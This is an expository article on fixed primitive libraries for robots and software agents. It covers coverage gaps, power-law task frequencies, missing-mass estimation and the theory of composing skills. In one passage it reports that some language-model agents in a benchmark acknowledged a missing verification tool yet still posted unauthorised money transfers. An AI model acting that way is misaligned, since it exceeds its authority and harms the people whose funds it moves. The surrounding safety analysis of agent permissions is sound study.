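# Rare tasks, fixed primitive libraries and the pressure to add raw control

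## What a primitive library is and what happens when nothing in it fits

Many robots and software agents can act only by choosing from a fixed set of ready-made actions, called primitives. The system can call a primitive but not rewrite it. Examples are "grasp at this point" for a robot and "create a support ticket" for a software agent (a program in which a language model carries out tasks on a computer). The set of primitives a system may call is its primitive library, usually called a tool catalogue in software. A high-level policy, today often a large language model, chooses which primitive to call and its settings. Beneath the library is the lowest layer that anything in the system can command, such as a robot's motor torques or hand displacements, or a computer's mouse and keyboard. Raw control means commanding that layer directly, and a pure library design does not give the high-level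 policy this control.

A library serves the tasks its designers had in mind but can fail on others. The coverage gap is the share of tasks encountered that the library cannot complete with one primitive or a combination of them. Each task in the gap gives the designers a reason to add something broader, up to raw control. How strong this pressure is in the long run depends on whether the gap shrinks as the library grows or is structural, meaning that no finite number of added narrow primitives would close it.

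### A kitchen robot with five skills

Take an invented kitchen robot with two arms and these five primitives:

| Primitive | Settings | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| move | arm, target point, speed | half a metre per second |
| grasp | hand, point, grip force | 100 newtons |
| release | hand | none |
| turn | hand, angle, twisting force | 120 degrees, 3 newton-metres |
| push | hand, direction, distance, force | 20 newtons |

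Dalal, Pathak and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning via Parameterized Action Primitives*, describe how such a call works. Their "lift" primitive has one setting, the height, for example 20 centimetres. The code adds that height to the hand's current position to get a target. A controller then repeatedly measures the remaining distance and drives it towards zero for a fixed run of 100 to 300 small steps, without input from the high-level policy. With ten primitives of three settings each, the policy outputs 40 numbers for each decision. Ten are for selecting the primitive and thirty are settings, of which the robot uses only the chosen primitive's three.

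Primitive libraries in research look much like the invented one. *RoboPARA* (2025), a planner for two-armed robots, uses "pick", "place", "slide_open" for drawers, "flap_open" for microwave doors and an "open_cap" that needs both arms. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) starts from five base primitives (move to a marked point, move by an offset, grasp, release and wait). In simulation, they completed 423 of 520 pick-and-place trials and one of the 80 trials of other tasks.

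The kitchen robot can easily open an ordinary jar by composition, which means completing a task by calling several primitives in sequence or together. It holds the jar in its left hand, grasps the lid with its right, turns it 120 degrees, releases it, turns the hand back and grasps again, repeating this until the lid comes off. Repeated grasping is a crude version of what real jar-opening takes, since a hand can rotate a lid only so far before the fingers have to shift their hold. In *Grasp2Twist* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a two-handed robot learned by trial and error to walk its fingers around the lid, with an 88% success rate across six household containers.

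Now the lid sticks. It needs five newton-metres, but "turn" stops at three, and the library has no entry for loosening lids. *The MacGyver Test* (2017) defines a MacGyver problem as a planning problem whose goal the agent cannot currently reach with the actions it has, although the wider world may contain a solution. The stuck jar resembles a MacGyver problem but may not be one.

### Why a designer would want the library fixed

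Raising the limit on "turn", or removing limits altogether, would let the robot open the jar at once, so keeping them requires good reasons. One is that an engineer can test each entry before the robot uses it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built a robot dog on this principle in *OpenGo*. A new skill enters its library only after code review and a trial in simulation. The skill's code then stays fixed, and the language model may only select skills and set their parameters within bounds. Their stated reason is that language models produce invalid calls, unsafe settings and plans that ignore the robot's body, and that a fixed skill layer limits the damage.

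Some machines allow a much stronger form of testing. In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2016) compute a "funnel" in advance for each manoeuvre in a library. A funnel is a region of positions and speeds that the robot provably stays inside during the manoeuvre, as long as disturbances keep within a stated bound. The robot then chains funnels as obstacles come into view, and the safety guarantee covers the whole chain.

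Most libraries offer nothing like that for chains, but they do give a reviewer a short list to check. The reviewer can work out what the worst possible call to each of the five kitchen primitives would do within its limits, and the answer will stay valid because the learned part of the system cannot invent a sixth motion. It can still combine harmless calls into a harmful sequence, for instance by grasping a pan of hot oil and then turning the hand, so checking each primitive makes review easier but does not complete it. *SafeMind* (2025), a benchmark of safety risks in robots directed by language models, assumes when choosing its skills that risk rises with the number of operations a robot can execute. That is plausible, but the benchmark does not measure it there.

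The same case appears in software security advice. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, from the list of language-model risks published by the security nonprofit OWASP, advises developers to avoid open-ended tools, such as one that runs any command on the computer. In its example, an application has to save some output to a file. A general command tool could do this but could also run any other command, whereas a tool that only writes files is limited to that task. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* gives app makers the same advice. Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in the new edition of OWASP's list (OWASP, 2026), which draws on thousands of real incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*.

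### The argument from rare tasks to raw control

Against these reasons stands an argument that a fixed library tends to undo itself. It runs as follows.

1. A primitive library is finite.
2. Tasks have a long tail: many kinds of task are each rare, but together they make up a sizeable share of demand.
3. So some of the tasks that the system meets will fit no primitive and no combination of primitives.
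4. Each such failure has a cost.
5. The cheapest repair is often one general primitive, broad enough to stand in for many narrow ones, and not a long series of narrow primitives.
6. That general primitive weakens the reasons for having a library, since nobody can test it thoroughly or list what it might do, and the high-level policy can use it to make new motions.

If all six hold, designers can move from a tidy library to nearly raw control through a series of decisions that each look sensible.

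The library is certainly finite, and the length of the tail of tasks can be calculated from task frequencies. But step 3 does not follow from steps 1 and 2, because a finite library may cover an unlimited range of tasks if its entries combine well, just as a finite alphabet can spell any number of words. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey of the field by Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), contrasts a menu with a vocabulary. The argument applies most strongly to menus, such as the one in SayCan, an early system in which a language model chose among pretrained robot skills. In its successor, Code as Policies, the model wrote small programs out of perception and control functions, and defined missing functions as it went.

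Step 5 is a claim about money and time. Suppose an engineer needs a week to build and test a narrow primitive, and the owners of the kitchen robot between them run into 200 kinds of uncovered task. Building 200 narrow primitives would take about four years, while building one primitive that moves the hand along any path with any force might take two months. This comparison leaves out the jars that the general primitive will break. Where breakage matters little, the general primitive is clearly the better choice. Dalal and colleagues, who trained their policies mostly in simulation, observed that a fixed library "cannot define all possible robot motions" and immediately added a "dummy" primitive that takes a raw displacement of the hand. For a robot that works beside people, narrow primitives could be the better choice.

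Primitives vary in how general they are. "Write any file" is broader than "write today's report" but far narrower than "run any command", so a designer can give up some of a library's benefits and keep others. Limits can also be placed outside the library, for example in the motors, and a broad primitive then does less harm.

### Five responses to an uncovered task

A system's fallback is what it does when no narrow primitive fits a task. It can refuse or stop, ask a person, use a general primitive or use raw control. Its designers can also add a narrow primitive for later tasks of the same kind.

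The robot can stop, set the jar down and report that it cannot open it. To do this, the high-level policy has to recognise that it lacks the means, which language models do unevenly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical software tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one in which it should hold back. Only an explicit refusal or a request for clarification counted as holding back; a silent halt did not. When the reason to hold back was a lack of suitable tools, the models handled both tasks in a pair correctly 67% of the time on average, with a range from 38% for GPT-4o to 96.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models date from early 2026 or before, and the best score suggests that the problem can be solved. In some failures, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing but still posted unauthorised 500-dollar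 transfers.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) distinguishes two mistakes that agents make when they should stop. They call tools that do not exist, or they misuse tools that do. A fixed library rejects the first kind of call. If the kitchen robot's policy calls "loosen lid", it gets an error message and the jar is unaffected. The library does not catch misuse, however. A "push" aimed at the rim of the lid is a valid call within its limits, and may knock the jar off the counter.

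Asking a person for help leaves the library unchanged but takes somebody's time. 1X sells this kind of help as a feature of its household humanoid. Its *NEO Home Robot* page says owners can schedule a company expert to guide the robot through a chore it does not yet know. A system can also ask for help before the robot moves. The gate in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) checks each spoken or written command and authorises it, defers to a human if critical information is missing, or rejects it if it finds a hazard it cannot prevent.

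Engineers can keep every advantage of the library by adding a new narrow primitive, such as "loosen lid" with a rubber strap and a torque limit of six newton-metres. *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse* (2026) recommends developing the missing skill and adding it without changing unrelated ones. The new primitive would come too late for the current jar, however, and would cover only lids.

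A general primitive for the kitchen robot would be "move the hand along this path with this force". It opens the jar, and it also frees a wedged drawer and a stiff tap. Raw control lets the high-level policy send torques to each joint. A general primitive still runs prewritten code, which can reject a force above some limit, whereas raw control sends the policy's commands to the motors without any such check in the library. The difference can be small in practice. The dummy primitive of Dalal and colleagues, for example, has the form of a primitive but gives the policy very nearly raw control. Some robots have no library and instead use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot motion.

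### Three questions inside "is the gap structural?"

The stuck jar helps separate three questions that people tend to conflate when they use the word "structural": whether the library can express the task at all, whether it can do so efficiently enough to be practical, and whether the high-level policy can find the right combination of primitives.

Repeated "turn" calls can't deliver five newton-metres, because the limit applies to each call. But hot water makes a metal lid expand more than the glass, and the lid may then turn at three newton-metres. The robot can grasp the jar, move it under the tap, push the lever, hold the jar there for a minute and try the lid again. If that works, the library was sufficient all along and the search had failed to find the right combination of primitives, so the jar was never a MacGyver problem.

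Even when a library can produce a motion, doing so may take too many calls to be worthwhile. Dalal and colleagues give the example of moving the hand in a circle. Their dummy primitive holds one fixed target for the length of a call, so it needs a large number of calls to approximate a circle. A policy with control at every small step would draw the circle smoothly.

*STEER* (Smith, Irpan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether robots could pour from a cup. One robot had been trained to pick objects up, knock them over and stand them upright. It could not pour, even under a person's direction, because none of those skills tilts a held cup. A second robot took fine-grained commands such as "move arm forward and left". A person could make it pour in 70% of trials, using an average of 15 commands, each given while watching the arm. Smith and colleagues then relabelled the existing demonstrations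 to yield skills such as "grasp from the side" and "reorient to horizontal". With these, a person succeeded in 90% of trials using five commands. A vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text) succeeded in 60% of trials when choosing among the same skills. With only ten trials per condition, the difference between the person's 90% and the model's 60% could be due to chance.

In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave several coding models the same library, which was rich enough for all five test tasks. After two rounds of feedback, the models' success rates ranged from 44% to 81%, compared with 82% for a human-written program. A missing primitive cannot explain this spread, but it reflects more than skill at combining library entries because the models could also write new code.

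The three failures need different repairs. A task that the library cannot express needs a new primitive, and one that takes too many calls needs a shortcut. If the policy fails to find a combination that would work, the policy needs improvement and the library needs no change. These failures look the same in a log that records only "jar not opened". Smith and colleagues' procedure distinguishes them by having a person replace the high-level policy, using only the same primitives, and recording whether the person completes the task and in how many calls.

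## How much demand a library of a given size leaves uncovered

A designer who accepts that some tasks fall outside the library still needs to know how many do, and how fast that number shrinks as engineers add primitives. The simplest way to estimate this is to sort tasks into kinds, rank the kinds from most to least common, and give each kind its own primitive. A library of n primitives then covers the n most common kinds and misses the rest. This estimate ignores composition, so it describes a library in which a single primitive handles each task.

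### The missed share and the exponent

Suppose the frequencies follow a power law, in which the k-th most common kind has a frequency proportional to k^(-a). The larger the exponent a, the more steeply the frequencies fall. The tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first when a = 2, and about a sixteenth as common when a = 1.2.

The missed share is the sum of k^(-a) over every kind after the n-th, divided by the same sum over all kinds. Call the second sum Z. It does not depend on n, and equals about 1.64 for a = 2 and 5.59 for a = 1.2. For the first sum, the area under the curve x^(-a) to the right of n is a close approximation, and that area is n^(1-a)/(a-1). So:

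missed share ≈ n^(1-a) / ((a-1) × Z)

As the library grows, the missed share falls in proportion to n^(1-a).

| Exponent a | Missed with 10 primitives | With 100 | With 1,000 | Library size that misses 1% | Growth that halves the missed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.06% | about 60 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 24% | 7.6% | 2.4% | about 5,900 | 4 times |
| 1.2 | 56% | 36% | 22% | about 5.7 billion | 32 times |

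The gap is structural in every row, since the list of kinds never ends and any finite library misses some of it. For a menu, the exponent matters more, because it determines whether adding narrow primitives is a practical remedy. At a week of engineering per primitive, the 60 primitives needed at a = 2 take a little over a year, while the 5.7 billion needed at a = 1.2 are not feasible.

If a is 1 or less, the list of kinds must be finite, because otherwise Z is infinite and the frequencies are undefined. With a = 1 and a million kinds, the thousand most common cover 52% of demand.

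In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) derived the same rule to explain why neural networks' errors fall smoothly as the networks grow. They proposed that a network acquires discrete skills in order of how often each is useful, and that these frequencies follow a power law. In a toy problem with 500 subtasks and a = 1.4, networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency. For real text, they sorted 10,000 predictions by a small language model into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill, and ranked the groups by size. The sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, compared with the 1.08 they expected from the error curves of larger models.

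That measurement has a reported uncertainty of 0.2 or more, which makes a very large difference near a = 1. Halving the missed share takes a library about five times as large at an exponent of 1.44, but 33 million times as large at 1.04. Predicting text is also very different from housework, so these exponents are at most a hint that the slow rows of the table are realistic.

In the table, every primitive takes the same effort to add, but a robot that learns its primitives from examples collected in ordinary use takes longer to learn the rare ones. Michaud and colleagues also calculated that if each skill needs a fixed number of examples, the missed share falls with the total amount of data D only as D^((1-a)/a). Halving that share then takes four times the data at a = 2 and 64 times at a = 1.2. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) compares this with a "Domino" model, in which a network learns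 skills one after another at a steady pace and rare skills take no longer than common ones. The Domino model is closer to what happens when engineers write primitives by hand.

Skills may also enter the library in an order other than most frequent first. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) reviews evidence that the order depends on prerequisites as well as frequency. Any departure from frequency order leaves more demand uncovered than the formula predicts.

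### Measured task frequencies

Recordings of people at work and at home give some idea of the real curve. In *HumanCOIN*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 12,500 hours of first-person video of people handling objects and labelled each step with one of 99 verbs. "Wipe" makes up 12.4% of the labels, "open" 9.9% and "fold" 7.8%. The ten most common verbs cover 60% of the labels, and the published shares of the top 30 add up to 88%. A robot with one primitive for each of the top ten verbs would therefore miss 40% of steps, and one with primitives for the top 30 would miss 12%.

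This falls much faster than a power law with a = 1.2, which would still leave 45% uncovered at thirty. But the list stops at 99 verbs, which shortens its tail. "Open" also includes jars, windows and parcels, which the kitchen robot could hardly open with one primitive. Occurrences are spread more evenly across objects than across verbs, and the ten most common of the 635 object classes cover only 42.5% of them.

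The same dataset shows that a library covers less demand when its contents are chosen by some criterion other than frequency. Its most heavily instrumented part uses only 40 verbs, largely because the tasks had to suit a fixed desk and short sessions. Those verbs cover 77.3% of the steps in the unscripted recordings, whereas the 40 most common verbs would cover about 93% of all labels.

Dividing tasks into finer categories lengthens the tail of rare ones. The household recordings in *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) span more than 600 kinds of task. The largest, kitchen organisation, takes up 9.1% of the recorded time, while 555 minor kinds together take up 30.1%, an average of about 0.05% each. A narrow primitive for a typical minor kind would therefore add about 0.05 percentage points to coverage.

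*HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,124 hours of video of skilled work from 12,227 people. Word frequencies in the video descriptions follow a power law with an exponent of 0.99 between ranks 10 and 1,000, and the last tenth of the hours still added about 39 verbs to a total of 1,429. However, words correspond only loosely to tasks, and Amirian and colleagues rebalanced the recordings across types of work, so the mix does not reflect how often each job occurs. All of these datasets also record what people do themselves, which may differ from what they would hand to a robot.

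Software agents seem to have much steeper curves. In the coding logs behind *TraceLab* (2026), Claude used 54 tools, and the top three accounted for over 80% of its calls. Codex used 31, and its top three accounted for 95%. *GenericAgent* (2026) reports that four tools accounted for 92% of calls in its runs of Claude Code, and notes that the rarely used tools still take up space in the prompt and give the model more options to choose from.

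These figures count calls, though, and some of the tools are general primitives. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), Bash, which runs any command on the computer, made up between 50% and 88% of calls on two of the task sets. Calls to one such tool can include many different commands, each rarely used, so concentrated calls are poor evidence that a few narrow tools would suffice.

The number of tools is an equally poor guide to coverage. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, matched 177,436 public agent tools to a US government catalogue of 18,796 work tasks and found a tool for only 2,060 of them (11%). Many of the remaining tasks are physical, and the matching was unreliable at this level of detail, so the 11% does not measure the coverage gap. But developers had mostly built more tools for the same common kinds of task. The matched tasks had 86 tools each on average,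 and two thirds of all the tools were for software and IT work.

### Estimating the gap from a log

A designer can estimate the gap without knowing the exponent. Suppose the kitchen robot's owners make 20 requests:

| Request | Times made |
|---|---|
| Open a jar | 6 |
| Wipe the counter | 5 |
| Load the dishwasher | 3 |
| Fold a towel | 2 |
| Descale the kettle | 1 |
| Free a wedged drawer | 1 |
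| Peel a mango | 1 |
| Thread a needle | 1 |

The Good-Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of requests. Here that is 4/20, so there is about a 20% chance that the next request will be of a kind not yet in the log. Statisticians call this chance the missing mass. If engineers give every kind in the log a working primitive, it is also the chance that the library won't cover the next request.

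The estimate works because the next request should behave much like the twenty already in the log. Comparing each of those with the other nineteen leaves only the four one-off requests without a match, so the estimated chance that the twenty-first will be of a new kind is 4/20. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) gives the general form, which also covers kinds with few records. For example, the two towel requests imply a 2/20 chance that the next request belongs to a kind seen exactly once.

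Twenty requests are too few to estimate uncovered demand precisely. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that the Good-Turing estimator, which it traces to I. J. Good and Alan Turing in 1953, has a worst-case mean squared error of about 0.62 divided by the sample size. The typical error can therefore be as large as 18 percentage points with 20 requests and 2.5 points with 1,000.

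An error of 2.5 points is still too large if the true gap is 1%. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the size of the gap for every set of frequencies. But Good-Turing achieves this when the frequencies follow a power law, and *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) shows that almost no method could converge faster. The estimate is therefore most trustworthy when the concern is a long tail.

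One example is rarely enough to build and test a primitive, so *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measures the share of cases whose kind has fewer than a chosen number of examples. In data from wearable motion sensors and in 275 hospital admissions, about 95% of cases belonged to kinds with fewer than five examples. Much of that figure comes from small samples and narrow kinds, since few detailed diagnosis codes will appear at least five times in 275 admissions.

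Every number in this section depends on how a kind is defined. When Pal and colleagues divided 14 physical activities by sensor angle and intensity of movement, they got 78 kinds and a larger uncovered share from the same recordings. In an extreme case, the work videos of Amirian and colleagues, 80.5% of the 72,754 episodes have a written description that no other episode shares. If each distinct description counts as a kind, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next episode is of a new kind is 80.5%, but if the dataset's 35 action families are the kinds, the estimate is at most 0.05%. For a primitive library, the right kinds are those that one primitive can handle completely, and engineers can find them only by trying the primitive on many examples.

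Narrower kinds of request also require a longer log. A designer needs about 30,000 requests to be 95% sure of seeing a kind that makes up one request in 10,000. Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) studied this trade-off in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* by sorting recorded highway traffic into catalogues of different sizes. They calculated how many recordings an engineer would need before treating each catalogue as complete, allowing for one undiscovered category of a chosen rarity.

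### Tasks with many steps

A long task fails if any of its steps falls outside the library. If each step has a 99% chance of being covered, independently of the others, a 20-step task has a 0.99^20, or about 82%, chance of success. For 99% of such tasks to succeed, coverage per step has to reach 99.95%. With a = 2, that takes about 1,200 primitives, while 60 are enough to cover 99% of single steps. With a = 1.2, fewer than 1% of 20-step tasks can be completed with a library of 1,000 primitives.

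Wu and colleagues' unscripted episodes average 11 steps, and their 40 desk-friendly verbs cover 77.3% of those steps. If steps were independent, only about 6% of 11-step episodes would be fully covered. The true share is probably higher, because steps in the same episode tend to be similar. Someone folding laundry, for example, folds many times. If the uncovered steps all fell in the same episodes, about 77% of episodes would be fully covered.

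Giving each kind of task exactly one primitive of its own is a simplification. Some primitives cover several kinds of task, as "turn" does for jars, taps and knobs. Other tasks need several primitives and stay uncovered until the library has all of them. Michaud and colleagues saw signs of this in language models, where most individual predictions improved at several model sizes, as if each drew on several skills.

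### Unequal stakes and changing demand

These sums count a missed request to peel a mango the same as a missed request to turn off the gas, although the consequences differ. Driving is an extreme case. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for unusual and difficult situations, such as a flock of birds or a falling scooter in the road. Automatic filters picked out 6,888 miles. Human reviewers kept about 30% of these, or 0.03% of the total, so a car that could handle only ordinary driving would cover 99.97% of its mileage and still be unfit for the road.

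*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) argues that rare events are also hard to learn from. Human drivers have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles. If only one example in a million carries information about danger, training on all the driving data gives a very noisy signal about how to improve. Under the paper's assumptions, the variance of that signal is at least a million times that of a signal from the dangerous examples alone. The paper proposes picking out the dangerous examples and training on those, though they are hard to identify.

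Pal and colleagues weight the frequency of each kind of request by how serious a failure would be. By that measure, missing 0.06% of requests is as bad as missing 60% if each failure is 1,000 times as serious. The weighting can also make the uncovered share matter less. If a kitchen robot's rare requests mostly involve mangoes and needles, and it stops safely when it cannot help, the 22% left uncovered at a = 1.2 may be tolerable.

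These calculations also assume that task frequencies stay constant. Stein found that tools for changing things, as opposed to reading or analysing them, rose from 27% to 65% of agent-tool downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. Downloads measure installations, not calls, so actual use may have shifted more or less than this. Still, a designer who had ranked kinds of task by the 2024 figures would have built for the wrong mix.

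The improvement itself may cause some of this change, because people bring harder tasks to a system once it starts to work. Suppose a = 2 and the kitchen robot's library grows from 10 primitives to 100. The share of the old demand that it misses falls from 5.8% to 0.6%. If 5% of its owners' requests are now of kinds they would never have tried before, and the library covers none of them, the robot misses about 5.6% of all requests. The miss rate in the log barely changes, even though the robot now does nearly everything its owners used to ask. A poor robot can have the opposite effect. Owners who have learned that it cannot free a wedged drawer stop asking, so the request disappears from the log and a Good-Turing estimate based on that log is too low.

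## What a finite set of primitives can reach by combination

A library can handle more kinds of task than it has primitives, because primitives can be combined. The kitchen robot's five primitives make 25 ordered pairs and about 9.8 million sequences of ten calls, not counting the choice of settings. Most of these sequences are useless, such as ten releases in a row, so their number is a poor measure of coverage. Coverage depends on how many different tasks the sequences complete, which can be calculated exactly for one kind of combination.

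### Two lessons, sixteen tasks

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated agent in a grid of four rooms with a goal in each. The agent learned two base tasks: reach either of the top rooms, and reach either of the left rooms. It could then do every task that "and", "or" and "not" can build from these two, without further training. One was to reach the bottom right room, where neither base task had given a reward. K base tasks can be combined into 2^(2^K) tasks, which is 16 for two, 256 for three and 65,536 for four. In a version with 40 goals, seven base tasks were enough, whereas an earlier method that could only combine tasks with "or" needed 40.

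Ordinary reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) gives each move in each position a value, the total reward the agent can expect after making it. This method relies on the agent learning a separate value for each goal, including goals that the current lesson did not reward. For "top and left", the agent takes the lower of the two lessons' values for each goal, and for "top or left" it takes the higher. It then heads for the goal with the highest resulting value.

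The sixteen tasks are therefore the sixteen possible subsets of four rooms, and the agent had learned the way to all four rooms in its first lesson. Combining tasks let it follow more instructions but did not let it reach any new place. *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) proves that when the outcome of every move is certain, two sets of learned values suffice for any number of goals. The agent learns one set with every goal rewarded and the other with none rewarded, then assembles any task by picking from one set or the other for each goal. A kitchen robot that can put a cup in any of 40 places could in this way follow about a trillion instructions about which places are acceptable, but it still could not open the stuck jar.

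The guarantee also fails when moves have uncertain outcomes. Suppose a robot throws a towel towards two baskets. If it aims at either basket, the towel lands in that one 80% of the time and otherwise on the floor. If it aims at the rim between them, the towel always lands in one of the two, with equal odds. The rim is the best aim when either basket will do, but a robot that combines its two single-basket skills never chooses it, because it hits a particular basket only half the time. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof proved that in the worst case every non-empty set of goals needs its own best action, and n goals have 2^n - 1 such sets.

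How much performance this loses depends on how unreliable the moves are. Nangue Tasse and colleagues relaxed their assumptions in additional experiments and still got policies that matched the best or came very close. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested a grid with 16 goals where up to half of all moves slipped. Their combined policies stayed near the best at low slip rates and fell further below it as slips increased.

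### Skills as long actions

Calling skills in sequence can produce outcomes that no single skill can. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) set out the standard theory of this for reinforcement learning, called the options framework. An option consists of the situations in which it may start, a rule that picks each small action while it runs, and a condition for stopping. For example, an option for opening a door may start when a door is present. It reaches for the knob, grasps and turns it, and stops when the door is open. A single small action also counts as an option, one that always stops after one step. The theory therefore covers both skills and raw control, and a designer can ask what is lost by removing the one-step options.

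Sutton and colleagues used a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. The agent had four one-step moves, which went the intended way two thirds of the time. It also had eight skills, two per room, for walking to each of the room's two hallways. When the goal lay in a hallway, a planner using only the skills found the best route from every cell after two rounds of calculation. After the same number of rounds, a planner using only one-step moves still had no useful value for most cells.

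When the goal was in the middle of a room, planning with skills alone could never completely solve the task, because no skill stopped there. In learning trials, the skills-only agent could at best run between hallways until a slip put it on the goal. With both skills and single-cell moves available, the planner worked cell by cell near the goal and room by room further away.

The general rule follows from the definitions:

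best value with skills only ≤ best value with skills and one-step actions = best value overall

The equality holds because an agent with every one-step action can ignore its skills whenever they do not help. Removing the one-step actions can only lower the best value or leave it unchanged. In *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks*, Nasiriany, Liu and Zhu (2021) kept a one-step motor action in their robot's library to fill the gaps left by its other primitives. The dummy primitive of Dalal and colleagues does not give the same guarantee, because each call commits the arm to one target for many small steps.

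A designer can recover some of the loss without adding primitives by letting the policy interrupt the ones it has. In another of Sutton and colleagues' examples, an agent crossed a plane using seven skills that each headed straight for a landmark. The best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, compared with 425 under raw control. When the agent could drop a skill as soon as switching looked better, it cut the corners and took 474 steps, recovering about 70% of the difference. Sutton and colleagues proved that switching in this way never lowers the expected reward, provided the agent's values for its skills are correct.

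Interrupting a skill before it finishes also changes what it does. Sutton and colleagues gave an agent one skill that brings a sliding mass to rest at position 1 and another that brings it to rest at position 2. Getting from 0 to 2 took over 200 steps when each skill ran to its end and 121 with interruption, because the mass no longer stopped halfway. Tests confirming that the first skill always ends at rest would not show what happens when the second skill takes over while the mass is still moving.

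### The best policy that a hierarchy permits

A library can also contain the right combination and still lead to a worse one. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) distinguishes the best policy overall from the best policy that a given hierarchy of subtasks permits, which he calls hierarchically optimal. He also defines a weaker standard, recursive optimality, under which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the subtasks beneath it.

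His example is a robot that starts in the left of two rooms and has to reach a goal in the right one. Two doors connect the rooms. The upper door's exit point is two moves from the goal, and the lower door's is six. A subtask called "Exit" takes the robot out of the left room by the shortest path. From a cell three moves from the upper exit point and two from the lower one, "Exit" takes the robot through the lower door, so the trip to the goal takes eight moves instead of the five it would take through the upper door.

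The hierarchy permits the shorter trip, since "Exit" could always use the upper door. A programmer can fix the fault by making "Exit" count the remaining distance from each door, two or six moves, but "Exit" then suits only that goal. Dietterich accepted recursive optimality because a subtask that ignores its context is easier to reuse. Designers of robot primitives make the same tradeoff. A "grasp" that always takes the firmest hold on a cup is reusable and easy to test, but the hand may cover the rim the robot has to pour from.

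Adding the one-step actions would make the best overall policy reachable again, but Dietterich notes that it is then hard to prove that the skills speed up learning, and that they may even slow it down. A smaller library leaves fewer options to search, which is a reason to restrict it that is unrelated to safety.

### Covering continuous motion with fixed moves

Grid worlds have a finite number of positions, but a robot arm moves continuously, so a finite list of fixed moves can only approximate what it might do. Suppose each move sends the arm to one posture, and that posture stands in for all others in a small cell around it. If the cell spans a fraction e of each joint's range and the arm has d joints, the cell fills e^d of the space of postures. Covering the whole space therefore takes

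(1/e)^d moves.

The smallest number of cells that covers a space is its covering number. Rearranging the moves cannot remove the exponent d, because cells of the same volume must still fill the space. Ten settings for each of seven joints make 10^7, or ten million, postures. Engineering one primitive per posture, at a week each, would take about 190,000 years. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Large Discrete Action Spaces* (2015) uses the same formula to count actions when each dimension of a control problem is divided into equal steps. According to *Curses, Blessings, and Surprises in High Dimensions*, Richard Bellman named this growth the "curse of dimensionality". The paper gives the example of 100 points spaced 0.01 apart along a line. The same spacing in five dimensions takes ten billion points.

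Composition makes the list much shorter. Seventy fixed moves, ten for each joint, can produce all ten million postures in seven calls. But the arm then moves one joint at a time and may hit a shelf on its way to the right posture. The remedy is to choose all seven joint positions before the arm moves. In *Discrete Sequential Prediction of Continuous Actions for Deep RL* (2017), the policy picks a value for one dimension at a time, which avoids the huge list but makes the decision process exponentially complex. In *Continuous Control with Coarse-to-fine Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the policy picks one interval of a dimension's range, divides that interval and picks again. Three rounds with three intervals each distinguish 27 values.

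Both methods can command nearly any motion, so they amount to raw control with a different way of choosing actions. *Continuous Control with Action Quantization from Demonstrations* (2021) uses human demonstrations to learn a short list of candidate actions for each situation. On robotics tasks, this worked better than leading methods for continuous control and needed less training data. A short list can be enough because people use only a small part of all possible motions. But a rare task may need a motion that nobody demonstrated, so covering rare tasks still depends on collecting more demonstrations.

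Primitives with settings are another way to avoid a long list of fixed ones. The kitchen robot's "move" accepts any target point, so it replaces a vast number of fixed moves. But this shifts the work of covering the space from building primitives to testing them. An engineer who wants to test every combination of ten values for speed and for each of three coordinates, with each arm, must run 20,000 tests.

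### Reaching every position with two motions

A result from control theory is much more encouraging, and parallel parking is a familiar example of it. A car cannot slide sideways, but a driver can move it sideways into a space by going back and forth while steering.

For example, a cart carrying the kitchen robot that can only roll forwards or backwards and turn on the spot can combine these two motions to move sideways, which neither does alone. The cart rolls forward 10 centimetres, turns left by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), rolls back 10 centimetres and turns right by the same angle. It then faces the way it started but stands about a centimetre to the right, because 10 × sin 0.1 is roughly 1. Fifty rounds, or 200 motions and 10 metres of rolling, shift the cart half a metre sideways.

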